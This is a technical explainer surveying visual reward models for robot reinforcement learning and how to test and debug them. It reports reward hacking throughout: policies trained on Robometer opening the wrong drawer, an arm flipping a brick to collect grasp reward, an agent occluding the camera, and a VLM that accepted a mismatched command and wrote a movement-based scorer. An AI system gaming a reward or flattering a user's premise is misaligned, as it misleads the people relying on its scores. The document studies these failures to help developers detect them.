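Flora, like RoboReward, grades how much of a task a robot has completed. The three newest general models did better than Robometer, which probably has far fewer parameters than a frontier model. RoboReward scored very low, partly because it was trained to give one grade for a whole episode, while this benchmark requires scores throughout. All the models did poorly on failure and recovery, even those that tracked ordinary progress well.

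Even a better model can score a video badly if the command doesn't match what the robot is doing. Memmel and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score the robot's progress at "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a short program that measured how much the image changed between frames, which rewards any movement. The researchers attribute this to a general tendency to accept the user's assumptions.

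Their method, D&A (for "describe and assess"), hides the command from the step that describes the video. The first request gives the VLM the video and the command and asks it to list the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones. The second supplies the video and this list, but not the command, and asks the VLM to describe what the robot does to the objects. The third supplies the description and the command, and the model writes down what success would look like and scores each moment against that. In the drawer example, the description might read "the gripper pulls out the top drawer", which is easy to compare with the command.

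The list of objects was essential. On Liang and colleagues' test videos, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a tau of 0.486 with a single plain request. With the blind description and the success criterion but no list, tau fell to 0.457, because the descriptions left out objects that mattered. With the list, it rose to 0.626. Using D&A, GPT-6 Astra reached 0.714 and Gemini 4 Argon 0.734, both above Robometer's 0.64. With GPT-6 Astra, the method also had a lower error than RoboReward on RoboReward's own benchmark.

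In one test, a real robot was told to put the fruit in a bowl but kept picking up an ice cream cone. D&A, with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, gave those attempts no reward, and success rose from 10% to 100% in about 90 minutes. TOPReward uses the probability that a VLM assigns to the answer "True" when asked whether the video matches the command. It gave high rewards for both the cone and the banana, and success ended at 5%.

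D&A is slow, and every request costs money. It also can't score details that its descriptions leave out. "The drawer is partly open" covers both 3 cm and 10 cm, and Memmel and colleagues list exact distances as a weakness. Some successes are easy to miss, such as pressing the enter key on a keyboard, which changes only the screen. In the paper's example, D&A got this right, while RoboReward and SOLE-R1, a model trained to reason about progress, scored a near miss as a success.

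### Choosing between binary, progress and per-step rewards

Lee and colleagues compared types of reward in simulation before they built their dataset. They trained the same VLM to predict one score per episode, which was either success or failure, a continuous progress score, or a progress score from 1 to 5. Policies learned much more slowly from predicted success than from either progress score. But when the simulator supplied the true success or failure, they learned about as fast as with predicted progress. The slow learning therefore came from prediction errors rather than from the binary reward itself. A wrong success-or-failure prediction reverses the whole reward, whereas a progress score of 4 instead of 5 still separates a good attempt from a bad one.

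The two progress scores worked about equally well. The researchers chose the five-point scale because people can apply it more consistently.

| Reward | When to use it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure at the end | The robot sometimes succeeds already, and a person or sensor can judge reliably | No signal if the robot never succeeds |
| Progress score at the end | A model has to judge, and attempts are short | Repeated partial credit for attempts that never finish |
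| Progress score at every step | The task is long or successes are rare | The robot may earn more by waiting than by finishing |

Per-step rewards can speed up learning. With rewards from a version of Robometer trained only on simulated data, learning two simulated tasks took a quarter to half as much practice as with a reward for success alone. However, the model must score images throughout each attempt. Wu and colleagues save time by computing a new score only every few steps and reusing the last one in between.

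The total reward also depends on whether the robot receives its progress score at each step or only the change in that score. Suppose the score rises evenly from 0 to 1 and the attempt ends when the drawer is fully open at step 30. If the reward at each step is the score, the robot gets 15.5 in total. A robot that opens the drawer to 80% at the same rate and holds it there until step 70 gets about 47. If the reward is the change in score, the first robot gets 1 and the second gets 0.8. This is potential-based shaping without a discount, with the model's score as the potential. It removes the benefit of waiting, but a robot can still gain from any behaviour that makes the model overestimate its progress at the end.

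A robot that already succeeds at the middle-drawer task once in ten attempts probably doesn't need a visual reward model for it. The arm in Lee and colleagues' drawer task went from 10% to 90% success with a person's yes-or-no judgments, and a switch on the drawer could provide the same information. A visual reward model is more useful when the commands keep changing and nobody can fit a switch for each one.

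## Testing a reward before training on it

A robot trained with a visual reward model will make attempts unlike any in the recordings the developers used to test the model. Even if the model does well on those recordings, the developers still need to know how it will score the attempts that training makes more common.

### Accuracy on recorded executions

Researchers usually start by testing the reward model's accuracy on held-out executions, which are recordings not used to train it. They often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

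*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. When the videos were ranked by the final scores of Robometer, RoboReward or GPT-6.1 Sol, the top tenth had about twice the share of fully completed tasks as a random selection. Such a ranking is useful for choosing which recordings a robot should imitate.

Judging changes within an attempt was harder. General-purpose models were much more likely than usual to lower their score after the robot dropped something, but hardly more likely to do so after it put an object in the wrong place. A wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks it against the command. Nine in ten of the labelled changes were progress, so a rule that always predicted progress beat half of the specialised models that used one camera. An accuracy figure is therefore of little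 use without the score of such a rule for comparison.

### Why a small error can still train a bad policy

Suppose a robot can earn the full reward by tipping the cabinet forward until the middle drawer slides out, and does this by accident in one attempt out of 1,000. A test set of 500 attempts has about a 61% chance of containing no such attempt. If it contains one, that scoring error barely changes the average error. After training on this reward, the robot may tip the cabinet every time.

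Fluri, Lang and colleagues put this conclusion in the title of a 2025 paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. Regret is the true reward the robot loses by following its learned policy instead of the best one. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise evaluates a learned reward by the true reward that the policy trained on it earns, not by its prediction error on the original data.

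*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that the size of a numerical error can mislead too. If the true reward for opening the middle drawer is 0.01 and the learned reward is −0.01, the error is only 0.02, but the robot learns to leave the drawer shut. A learned reward of 100 is much further from the true value but produces the right behaviour.

Testing a reward by training a policy and watching it takes a lot of time and computation, and a failure doesn't show whether the reward or the learning algorithm is to blame. A success can also be misleading. Suppose the owner wants the middle drawer open and would otherwise prefer all three shut, but the reward ranks an open top drawer second. The robot passes the test by opening the middle drawer, but when that drawer jams, it opens the top one.

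### Comparing two rewards without training

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a way to compare a learned reward with the true one directly. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes any potential-based shaping, since shaping doesn't change which policies are best:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

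Here $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions drawn at random. The second step takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Rewards that differ only in scale and shaping have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71, and exactly opposite ones 1. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

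$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. $K$ is the largest factor by which an optimal policy for either reward makes some transition more often than the chosen set contains it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lVert R\rVert_2 = 0.5$ and $K = 10$, the bound is 8,000 times the distance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound says something new only when the distance is below 0.0125.

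The choice of transitions matters as much as the formula. To demonstrate this, the researchers designed a reward called Mirage for a simulated maze. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited spot, where it pays more than the goal does. They compared it with a network trained on correct reward labels:

| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert's moves | Distance, both | True return after training |
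|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks closer to the true reward than the network does when the test uses only random moves or only expert moves, even though it trains a far worse policy. Mixing the two reveals the error, because the expert moves get past the wall and the random moves then lead away from the goal. A test that only queries a reward can't reveal errors on transitions missing from the test.

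Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object that the bound covers only policies optimal for one of the two rewards, and training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy. They propose distances that also account for the transition probabilities and bound the worst-case regret from above and below.

Both methods are hard to use for the drawer robot because they need a true reward for comparison, which Gleave and colleagues say is rarely available outside benchmarks. An exact EPIC calculation also needs every transition, so *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes it as feasible only in small environments. Larger ones need an approximation. EPIC also expects a reward for each transition, whereas Robometer's score depends on several frames from a whole attempt. EPIC is most useful for checking reward code in a simulator.

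### Success and wrong-object failures can rise together

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026 preprint) measured what happens when a robot trains against a visual reward model that looks accurate. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The top drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the top drawer more than 20 mm further and failed to open the middle one.

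The policy was a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a short series of actions over several steps. It had learned from demonstrations and succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, with wrong-object failures in another 14.1%. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on 5,040 attempts per run. They repeated this with different rewards and used the simulator's record of the drawers to label the outcomes. The table gives the changes in percentage points on 512 test attempts for each trained policy:

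| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success score | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe for practice | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| How far the middle drawer was open, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point difference in the last row is within the margin of error. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both increased in all five training runs with Robometer's success score. A developer who followed only the success rate would have seen it rise from 17% to 27% but missed that the share of attempts that failed on the wrong drawer rose to 25%.

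The researchers ran the trained policies on a real Franka arm without further training, in a copy of the simulated scene. These are percentages of 120 trials:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Trained on the simulator's measurement | 20.0 | 10.0 |

The 14-point difference in wrong-object failures between the two trained groups has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Robometer's gain in success over the original policy on the real robot is not statistically clear.

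### How one accuracy figure hides the wrong drawer

On the original policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. That figure combines two kinds of failure. If $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object,

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong object}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}}$$

Failures made up 82.8% of attempts and wrong-object failures 14.1%, so $\lambda = 14.1/82.8 \approx 0.17$. The AUROC was 0.539 for successes against wrong-object failures and 0.914 against the rest:

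$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.85$$

Robometer was therefore very good at recognising attempts in which little happened, but when the robot had opened a drawer, it was close to guessing whether it was the right one. Even if it had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. On a second drawer layout, with a different starting policy, Robometer usually did rank wrong-object failures above successes. Its AUROC against those failures was 0.372 across the original and trained policies, while its overall AUROC was 0.813.

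### What training does to the mix of outcomes

Many training methods keep the new policy close to the old one by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the behaviour of $\pi$ has moved from that of the original policy $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each execution $\tau$ by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward:

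$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Take round numbers similar to those in the drawer experiment, give every attempt of one type the same score, and set $\beta = 0.5$:

| Outcome | Share before | Score | Weight | Share × weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.17 | 0.60 | 3.32 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.14 | 0.55 | 3.00 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Other failure | 0.69 | 0.10 | 1.22 | 0.84 | 0.46 |

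The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 1.83. Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common at the expense of the other failures. With a large $\beta$, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts, about 0.25 here, so wrong-object failures can become more common even though they score lower than successes.

Stronger optimisation makes the problem worse at first. With $\beta = 0.1$, the shares become 0.65, 0.33 and 0.02. Successes would eventually take over in this simplified example, but real scores vary within each type, and strong optimisation favours whichever type has the highest individual scores. In one of Luo and colleagues' experiments, training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy, and wrong-object failures had most of the top scores. After training, these failures rose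 from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

Across 26 comparisons with this restricted kind of training, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. The formula is less exact for ordinary training, which can also create behaviour that the original policy never showed. For the main Robometer experiment, the formula gave a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, while the measured rise over eight runs was 10.2 points. The researchers set $\beta$ from the reward gain that training reached, so they calculated the 7.2-point figure after training.

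### A check that needs no training

The direction of the change is easier to forecast. Luo and colleagues run the original policy, label each attempt by outcome, score it with the proposed reward, and compare the average scores for each outcome. If wrong-object failures score higher than competing attempts, the prediction is that training will make those failures more common. This check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

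A failure should be compared with the attempts it replaces, which depend on the task. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so it should be compared with the average of all attempts. A second task was to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block beside a decoy cube. The policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the target and should be compared with successful stacks.

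| Training on a visual reward | Average for wrong object | Average for competing attempts | Prediction | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Rise | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Rise | 14% → 26% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Rise | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No rise | 18% → 0% |

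The two stacking rows differ only in which cube was in which position. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube the robot used, so training pushed the policy towards that position. In a third arrangement, which mixed near-red and blue decoys, the check again predicted no rise, and the rate fell to zero. The researchers finalized all three stacking predictions before training.

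The fourth row also shows how the check could go wrong. The wrong-object stacks averaged 0.52, well above the 0.34 average for all attempts, so someone applying the drawer version of the rule would have predicted a rise and rejected a reward that worked.

The check was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them the prediction was made in advance. This is a good record, but the studies covered only two tasks, mostly used one reward model, and trained each policy for a single task. A VLA that handles hundreds of commands makes more kinds of mistakes, and the check covers only those that somebody has thought to label.

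### Putting the other drawers back

When the check predicts a problem, training more gently only delays it, so Luo and colleagues changed the images instead. After each simulated attempt, they restored the simulator's state at each of the eight frames that Robometer uses, returned every object the command didn't name to its starting pose, and rendered the frames again. For example, if the robot pulls a top drawer that the command didn't name, the new frames show the robot moving while the drawer stays in place.

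This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures in the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, and left the average score of successes almost unchanged at 0.61. After training with these images, the success rate rose by 14.1 points and the rate of wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own measurement. In the stacking arrangement where the robot had been stacking the decoy, success rose from 19% to 82% and the robot never stacked the decoy. On the real arm, policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores.

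Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. It would have rejected 85 of the original policy's 88 successes, because the robot had nudged another drawer that far. After training on this rule, the robot succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts.

The repair requires no outcome labels, but somebody has to specify which simulated object is "the middle drawer". With that information, the simulator could often measure success directly, as it could here. The method is more useful when the objects are easy to identify but success is hard to define in code, as with folding a towel neatly.

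It also hides side effects. If the robot knocks over a vase while opening the drawer, the vase is standing again in the images that Robometer scores, so knocking it over would need a separate penalty.

### What to test, in order

These tests are ordered from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most. Failing one is a good reason not to start training, but passing one rules out only the errors it checks for.

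1. Swap the object names. Record three videos, each with a different drawer opened, and score each under all three commands. Every video should score highest under its own command. Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on all pairings of videos and commands from a set of tasks, but the commands should also name neighbouring objects. With "pick up the cup", Robometer's average scores on Luo and colleagues' drawer videos fell below 0.02. With "open the top drawer", the average for attempts that had opened the middle drawer rose from 0.68 to 0.75.

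2. Paraphrase the command. "Pull out the middle drawer" should give nearly the same scores as "open the middle drawer". The change matters if it is large compared with the gap between right and wrong attempts. In the same videos, successes averaged only 0.06 more than wrong-object failures, so a new wording that moved scores by 0.1 could matter more than the choice of drawer. RoboRMBench, a set of 2,390 trajectories, tests reward models for this.

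3. Score near misses. Include a drawer that stops just short of the threshold, a gripper that pulls at a handle and slips off, a drawer that opens and slides shut again, and a view in which the robot's arm hides the drawer. None of the models in the survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues could report that a view was insufficient, so the developer has to look for confident scores on the hidden drawer. Shortened videos of successes, which Lee and colleagues used for training, are a cheap start, but real failures are better. The same recordings may also improve the model. When Tian, Wu and Bajcsy gave GVL examples of failures in *Position* (2026), written descriptions hardly helped, while videos improved its ranking of simpler kinds of behaviour.

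4. Average the scores by failure type. Run the policy that will be trained, label what happened in each attempt, and apply Luo and colleagues' comparison. On a real robot, a person can label the videos. Rare failures need many attempts: one that occurs 1% of the time has about a 30% chance of not appearing in 120 attempts.

5. Train briefly while a person watches. The person should record which object moved without seeing the reward, and then compare the two records, much as *SOLE-R1* (2026) compares perceived with true success. A small rise in the failure rate is easy to miss this way. On the second drawer layout, wrong-object failures had risen by only 0.7 points a quarter of the way through training. It is more efficient to watch the attempts with the highest scores. Of the 20,992 attempts that Luo and colleagues collected on that layout, 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest were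 wrong-object failures.

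## Finding out why a trained robot does the wrong thing

Suppose a robot practises "open the middle drawer" overnight. By morning its average reward has risen sharply, but the middle drawer is still shut. The fault could lie in how the system interpreted the command, which drawer it chose, a term of the reward, the model that scores the images, or the learning algorithm. Changing one of these at random and retraining may get this drawer open without fixing the fault, which would then reappear when the robot is used in another kitchen.

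To find the cause, the developer needs a record of each attempt: the goal the software derived from the command, an outline of the drawer it chose, the value of every reward term at every step, and the camera images. Somebody also has to look at the real drawer, because any number in the record could be wrong.

### Score a success first

The most useful first test is to open the middle drawer by steering the arm remotely, then score that demonstration with the same reward. If the robot's own attempts score as high as the demonstration, the reward is at fault, and a better learning algorithm would not fix the problem. If the demonstration scores clearly higher, the reward ranks the two correctly, and the robot has not learned how to get the higher score. For example, a robot whose reward has risen from 5 to 60 during training is still doing poorly if the demonstration scores 110.

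The demonstration has to be about as fast as the robot. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.74 at step 30 but only 0.05 at step 300, so a slow human operator could score lower than a robot that does nothing useful. Replaying the recorded movement at full speed avoids this.

The remaining observations narrow the fault down to one part:

| Faulty part | What the developer sees with the drawer shut |
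|---|---|
| Reading of the command | The derived goal is wrong in words, for example "gripper at the middle drawer" |
| Grounding | The goal is right, but the measured value changes when someone slides the top drawer, not the middle one |
| Reward terms | The term for opening the drawer is 0, and other terms add up to a high total |
| Image scorer | The model gives a high score to images of the right drawer, and a ruler shows that it is shut |
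| Learning algorithm | The demonstration scores clearly higher than the robot's attempts |

A robot can have several of these faults at once, so the developer should repeat the comparison after each repair.

### Wrong goal or wrong drawer

If the derived goal is "gripper at the middle drawer", the software has mistranslated a command to change an object as a command to reach it. MacGlashan and colleagues' system could similarly confuse "robot in red room" with "block in red room". The fix is to correct the translation and test it on other commands. A penalty for leaving this drawer shut would only hide the error, because the robot would still move to the fridge and stop there when told to open it.

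Sometimes the software interprets a command correctly, but the robot still doesn't do what the speaker expected. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) calls a reward misspecified when the resulting behaviour fails to meet the user's expectations, and traces some cases to users' false beliefs about the robot. For example, an owner might say "take hold of the middle handle", believing that the robot always pulls what it holds. Translating the command more accurately wouldn't make the robot pull the handle. The paper's method uses the possible causes of the mismatch to choose questions that reveal what the user originally wanted.

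If a grounding fault makes the software measure the top drawer instead of the middle one, the robot may earn full reward without moving because somebody left the top drawer open. Closing all the drawers before each attempt would prevent this, but the robot would then learn to open the top drawer. The only fix is to make the software measure the middle drawer.

### A term that rewards something else

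The flipped Lego block that Krakovna and colleagues describe comes from an experiment in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017). A simulated arm had to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another within 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. In one version of the shaped reward, the arm received 0.125 per step for having its fingers around the first brick, 0.25 once that brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 once the bricks were stacked.

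The second term is based on the assumption that the brick can be that high only if the arm is holding it. While designing the reward, the researchers measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent earned the grasping reward by flipping it over. A log of the separate terms would immediately show a grasping reward when the fingers held nothing. Measuring from the right point fixes the error. A penalty for flipping would leave the error in place, and the agent might tilt the brick against its neighbour instead.

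Popov and colleagues found two other failures. In one, the reaching and grasping rewards led to a grip that was useless for stacking. In the other, the agent held the brick but never stacked it, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it started receiving the stacking reward.

That second case shows how reward and learning can fail together. Suppose 50 steps remain, letting go takes 5 steps without reward, and a failed attempt earns nothing. Holding on earns $50 \times 0.25 = 12.5$, and a successful stack earns $45 \times 1 = 45$. Trying to stack is better only if the chance of success is above $12.5/45$, or about 28%, and an agent early in training is far below that. A skilled demonstration would outscore the robot, so the first test would point to the learning algorithm, but changing the reward solved the problem. With only the three fixed rewards of 0.125, 0.25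 and 1, the agent never got past grasping. It learned the whole task when the researchers added terms that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second.

### Whether better learners exploit the reward more

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do more damage with a wrong reward. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated problems: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained policies on each faulty reward, varying network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured the results with the true reward.

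In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the faulty one rose. In four of those five, the drop was sudden, which the researchers call a phase transition. One faulty reward measured the average speed of cars near a motorway ramp, although the true aim was to keep the average journey short. Small networks learned to merge their car into the traffic. Larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp, which let the more numerous cars on the motorway drive faster but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

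Longer training had a similar effect in the Atari game, where the true reward first rose with the faulty one and then fell. More precise control also lowered the true reward in the traffic problem. None of these experiments used a robot arm, and in four of the nine cases the faulty reward did not cause this kind of harm. The experiments show that extra capability can turn a tolerable reward into a bad one, but not how often this happens.

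The developer of the drawer-opening robot can run a small version of this test on policies saved during training. If an earlier policy opened the drawer more often than a later one but earned less reward, the reward function is at fault. Going back to the earlier policy, or to a smaller network, hides the fault until somebody trains for longer. The success rate can drop suddenly, so a steady rise so far is weak evidence that it will keep rising.

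Three kinds of error account for Pan and colleagues' nine rewards, and each could leave a drawer shut:

- The weights are wrong. The bonus for being near the handle outweighs the reward for opening the drawer, as with the robot that hovered by the handle.
- The reward measures the wrong quantity. It tracks how far the gripper has moved outwards, and the gripper has slipped off.
- The reward covers too little. It checks the drawer halfway through the attempt, and the drawer slides shut afterwards.

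A positive correlation between the reward and the true result doesn't rule out any of these. Pan and colleagues found such a correlation in most of their cases, including some where the agent exploited the reward. Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models trained better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 on three simulated robot tasks. That result helps a developer choose between reward models, but the chosen model could still be at fault when the robot leaves the drawer shut.

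Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they tested had an AUROC below 60% on at least one of five problems, and guessing would score 50%. Unusual behaviour is therefore a reason to watch the robot, but the robot may have found a better way to do the task, such as opening a drawer.

### Images that fool the scorer

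In 2017 research on learning rewards from human judgements, a grasping agent held its gripper between the camera and the object. A person judged the agent, so replacing an image model with a person would not have helped. A camera image doesn't directly show depth, so a gripper well in front of a drawer handle can cover the same pixels as one holding it.

Adding a second camera at the side of the cabinet shows whether the first camera's view is the cause. If the evaluator's score for the same moment drops with the side view, the first view was inadequate. Using both views, or a depth reading, throughout training fixes this. More labels from the original camera would not help with moments that look identical from that angle.

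If the view is clear and the score is still wrong, the error comes from the model. A second model is a poor check when it is closely related to the first. In one example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), the correct score was 1 out of 5, but the two RoboReward models gave 4 and 5, and two Qwen3-VL models without reward training gave 5. The RoboReward models are trained versions of Qwen3-VL, so agreement among the four is little evidence that the robot succeeded. A ruler or a switch on the drawer is a better check.

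### False positives and false negatives

When the command is to open a drawer, an image scorer can wrongly reward a shut drawer or fail to reward an open one. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares these two kinds of error in three games: Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure; Minigrid, a grid-world puzzle; and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. The agents followed written instructions, and a VLM rewarded them when it scored their behaviour as highly similar to the current instruction.

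The researchers first created mismatched pairs of instructions and recordings by reversing the recording, putting "do not" in front of the instruction, swapping the order of two steps, or removing a step. The models still gave many of these pairs high scores. A developer can try this with the recording of the shut drawer. If "do not open the middle drawer" scores about as high as the original command, the model is probably responding to the objects and words the two commands share rather than to what happened.

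To compare false negatives with false positives, Huang, Liu and colleagues replaced the VLM with a perfect detector of completed steps and added each kind of error separately. One version failed to reward a percentage of the correct states. The other rewarded every correct state but also gave a single reward of 0.1 at wrong locations covering a percentage of the map. The false positives reduced the final score more, probably because a missed reward leaves the agent searching as before, while a false one draws it towards a place from which it still has to do the whole step.

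However, the percentages don't measure the same thing. A tenth of the map contains many more places than a tenth of the correct states, so the experiment doesn't show how many missed successes are as harmful as one false reward. The researchers also acknowledge that their long tasks with very rare rewards may exaggerate the effect. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) similarly argues that a robot's reward model should make few false positives but still recognise enough successes for the robot to learn from.

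Their remedy, BiMI, replaces the similarity score with

$$r = \max\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{p \ge \hat{q}\} - f,\ 0\bigr)$$

where $p$ is the similarity and $\hat{q}$ is a threshold set from examples of real successes. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the similarity reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, and the agent can collect the reward only once per instruction. The frequency $f$ is the share of steps at which the model reported success under the previous policy. If the model called the drawer open at 95% of steps, the reward falls to 0.05.

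These scores are for one of the two VLM reward methods they tested. The novelty reward comes from DEIR, an existing method that rewards an agent for observing something new, regardless of the instructions.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| VLM | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| VLM with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
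| VLM with BiMI, and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The plain VLM reward was worse than no extra reward in all three games. BiMI helped in two of them, but combining it with novelty worked much better than novelty alone only in Montezuma. In Crafter, the agents did better without the VLM.

BiMI also limits the damage from a bad scorer without correcting it. The threshold is set from real successes, so it controls how many successes the model misses, but a shut drawer that scores as high as an open one still passes the threshold. The frequency term doesn't distinguish between the two either, so it may also reduce the reward for a robot that opens the drawer early and leaves it open. Fixing the scorer itself means training it on failures that look like success, or measuring the drawer another way.

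### Perceived and true success

*SOLE-R1* tests an image scorer under harder conditions than most studies. The robot starts with random movements, has no demonstrations, and gets its only reward from the scorer. At each step, the scorer receives the command, the first image, the latest images and its previous progress estimate. It writes a short explanation of what has changed, for example that the gripper is closer to the handle but the drawer has not moved. It then estimates progress on a scale from −100 to 100, and the software clips and rescales this number to make the reward.

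The researchers, from MIT and the RAI Institute, built the model from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. They used 1.2 million explanations from 41,000 videos, along with general data on spatial relations and changes between images. To produce failures in simulation, they inserted random actions into expert demonstrations, so that some attempts went wrong and others recovered. To produce them in real videos, they played stretches backwards. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for progress estimates close to the correct value.

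They tested it on 40 tasks it had not seen, in four simulators and on a real arm. Robots trained on its scores reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Specialised reward models achieved almost nothing, except in one simulator, where Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND exceeded 40% success on four tasks. Robometer had worked well with a pretrained policy, so a reward that works for a competent robot may be useless to one learning from scratch.

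The paper then plots each task by two numbers. Perceived success is the highest progress estimate in an attempt, averaged over attempts by the final policy. True success is the corresponding average of the highest true reward. Applied to the drawer, the four possible results are:

| Perceived | True | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The robot opens the drawer |
| High | Low | Reward hacking: the robot has found behaviour that the model overrates |
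| Low | Low | The signal is too weak: the model sees that the drawer is shut but gives the robot too little guidance |
| Low | High | The model misses real successes |

When GPT-5 and the Gemini models scored the robot, most failures came from reward hacking, where the robot earned high scores without doing the task. SOLE-R1's failures more often came from a weak signal. The robot hovered near an object or tapped a handle repeatedly while its score stayed low. The two problems need opposite fixes, because a stricter scorer helps against hacking but gives a robot with a weak signal even less to learn from.

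A single bad image can raise the highest estimate, so the developer should also plot the untrained policy's perceived success. If it is already high, the model is noisy. If it starts low and climbs during training while the drawer stays shut, the robot has learned to exploit the model.

*Dream2Reward* (2026) instead tracks the gap over time, subtracting the true success rate from the average model reward over the last quarter of the policies saved for evaluation. In its microwave-closing test, many policies trained with a rival model, Robo-Dopamine, gained reward without getting closer to finishing. Neither measure detects every fault, because successes and wrong-drawer failures can rise together, as they did in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

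### How far to trust the comparison

SOLE-R1 won a comparison that its own developers ran. It saw views from the wrist and from an outside camera, while GPT-5 and Gemini saw only the outside view because both did better that way in a trial on 10 simple tasks. On the real arm, the general models also scored only half of the images. Each real task had a single training run, and an attempt counted as a success if the robot met the condition at any moment, so a drawer that opened and slid shut again would count.

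There is little outside evidence. Memmel and colleagues' keyboard example, which SOLE-R1 got wrong, is a single case from a competing group. The general models in the comparison also date from 2025. The advantage over them was large enough that differences in camera views probably don't explain all of it, but another group needs to reproduce the figure of 24 tasks.

### What the scorer got wrong

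The researchers reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause. These are the percentages for three of the models:

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| Could not tell an object's state from the view | 29 | 11 | 13 |
| Took proximity or alignment for progress | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Saw a success that did not happen | 9 | 42 | 38 |
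| Other | 13 | 15 | 12 |

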